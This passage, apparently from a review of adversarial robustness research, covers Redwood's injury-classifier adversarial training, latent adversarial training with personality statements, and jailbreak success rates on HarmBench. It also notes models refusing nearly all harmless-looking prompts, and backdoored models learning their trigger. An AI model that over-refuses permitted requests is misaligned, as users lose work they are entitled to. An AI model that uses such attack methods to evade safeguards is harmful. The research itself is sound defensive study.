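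The weakest part of this evidence is that the comparison relied on a language model as judge, with no human judges. A language model may give high ratings for the same superficial qualities as a reward model does. The choice of judge can matter a lot. People judged 83% of Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model successful, while Llama 405B, a large language model, judged only 24% successful.

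### Rare failures in an injury classifier

An earlier paper, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), addressed failures so rare that ordinary testing might never find them. It used a language model to continue short stories and a classifier intended to reject every continuation in which somebody was injured.

They trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, then attacked it in three rounds:

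1. Contractors wrote excerpts that contained an injury but that the classifier rated as safe.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these excerpts, and the team kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

People labelled the results, and after each round the team trained a new classifier. Each was trained on the same total number of excerpts, so later classifiers had no advantage from more data.

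| Measurement | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

After adversarial training, failures took about twice as long to find, including when people searched by hand. The remaining failures also seemed less blatant, although this rests on one researcher's ratings of ten excerpts per classifier. Excerpts that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, so most of its faults were old ones that adversarial training had not removed.

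The rate of missed injuries in ordinary stories did not change. It was already very low because the team rejected any continuation that the classifier rated more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury. There were only two misses to begin with, so even 100,000 test excerpts could not have revealed a modest improvement.

Redwood Research later called the tone of its original announcement "too positive" in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. With the tool, a researcher needed only about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

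Redwood Research suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the contractors' examples. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues found that training backdoored models on imitation triggers taught them to recognise the real trigger more precisely. The contractors also tended to write borderline cases, because they had to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text. The classifier therefore trained on few of the blatant failures that mattered most. Redwood recommends rewarding attackers for the worst failures they can find, and retraining the model much more often so that attackers can't keep repeating one trick.

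The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and many of its mistakes probably came from misunderstanding the story. A current model would make fewer of these mistakes, but that would not show whether adversarial training had removed the failures nobody found.

### Personality statements and dangerous requests

Targeted LAT, which perturbs a model's hidden activations to draw out a particular unwanted response, normally needs examples of the harm it is meant to prevent. Two papers from 2026 test whether it can work without such examples. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on 66 statements, mostly from a public collection of personality-test items. Each model learned to agree with 45 desirable statements, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 undesirable ones, while the adversary perturbed its hidden activations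 to make it give the opposite answer.

The idea is that a model contains many possible characters, and a jailbreak brings out a bad one. If training makes a good character more stable, the model should refuse dangerous requests that were not in its training data.

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) developed the method further in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, using only undesirable statements. Some describe treating people badly ("I insult people"), but none mentions a dangerous request. The next table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The Llama 3 results come from Le and colleagues, and the Mistral results from Merzouk and colleagues.

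| Attack | Llama 3 8B, original | With ordinary LAT | With personality LAT | Mistral 7B, original | With personality LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 17 | 0 | 5 | 79 | 33 |
| GCG | 27 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 3 |
| AutoDAN (jailbreak templates) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 18 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 1 |
| PAIR | 25 | 2 | 3 | 73 | 25 |
| TAP (rewording the request) | 26 | 6 | 6 | 68 | 17 |

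On Llama 3, using personality statements worked almost as well as using thousands of harmful requests. On six further collections of harmful requests, failures fell from an average of 6.9% to 2.6%. Merzouk and colleagues report rates near zero for Qwen3-8B as well. The method helped Llama 2 much less, with the success rate of GCG attacks falling only from 40% to 34% and that of TAP attacks from 21% to 20%.

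Le and colleagues tried many combinations of settings and chose the one with the lowest attack success among those that reduced the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by no more than 2%, so their figures may be somewhat optimistic. Merzouk and colleagues reused their Qwen settings for Mistral but stopped after 8 training steps instead of 30.

### Lost ability and needless refusals

Le and colleagues report a worst performance loss of 0.9%, but their Llama 3 results include larger losses. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.0% to 61.4%, and the conversation score fell from 7.9 to 7.3 out of 10. The score for school-level mathematics fell only slightly, from 75.4% to 73.7%, while ordinary LAT cut it to 45.8%. Mistral's MMLU accuracy stayed at 61%, but its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 68% to 59%.

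These tests contain few sensitive questions, so a model could pass them and still refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Both teams checked for this with 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. Le and colleagues' Llama 3 refused 97.3% of them, only slightly fewer than the 99.6% refused after ordinary LAT. A model that refuses nearly all of these prompts has not learned to tell harmless requests from harmful ones, though Le and colleagues describe the result as better calibration. Merzouk and colleagues had a better result with Qwen, which refused 53% before training, 66% after training on personality statements and 99% after ordinary LAT.

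### Adversary or data?

The gain could come from the personality statements, from the adversary, or from teaching a model to say no. Le and colleagues tested the statements by reversing the answers, so that Llama 3 learned to agree with undesirable traits. The TAP attack then succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% against the original model. They conclude that the traits are responsible, although the reversed version still resisted the GCG attack slightly better than the original.

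With Qwen, by contrast, Merzouk and colleagues found that reversed answers, randomly shuffled answers and statements about irrelevant traits, such as artistic interests, could each bring the success of direct requests down to 5% or less. But these versions lost much more general ability, and a badly damaged model may fail to give a harmful answer only because it can't answer anything well. At the same level of attack success, the undesirable statements with correct answers preserved at least 19% more of the MMLU score than any alternative, so the statements seem to matter mostly for preserving general ability.

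The training instructions also included a sentence that allowed the model to refuse to answer and supplied the wording for a refusal. Merzouk and colleagues removed that sentence and retrained Qwen. Direct requests then succeeded 4% of the time, so the sentence does not explain the result.

Some evidence suggests that the adversary contributes. With the same statements, attack success fell as the perturbation radius grew, though increasing the radius above 1 helped little, and perturbing the middle layers worked best. But neither team reports training on the statements with no perturbation or with random perturbations of the same size. Casper and colleagues included random perturbations in their tests of LAT, and the same comparison here would take only minutes on a single GPU.
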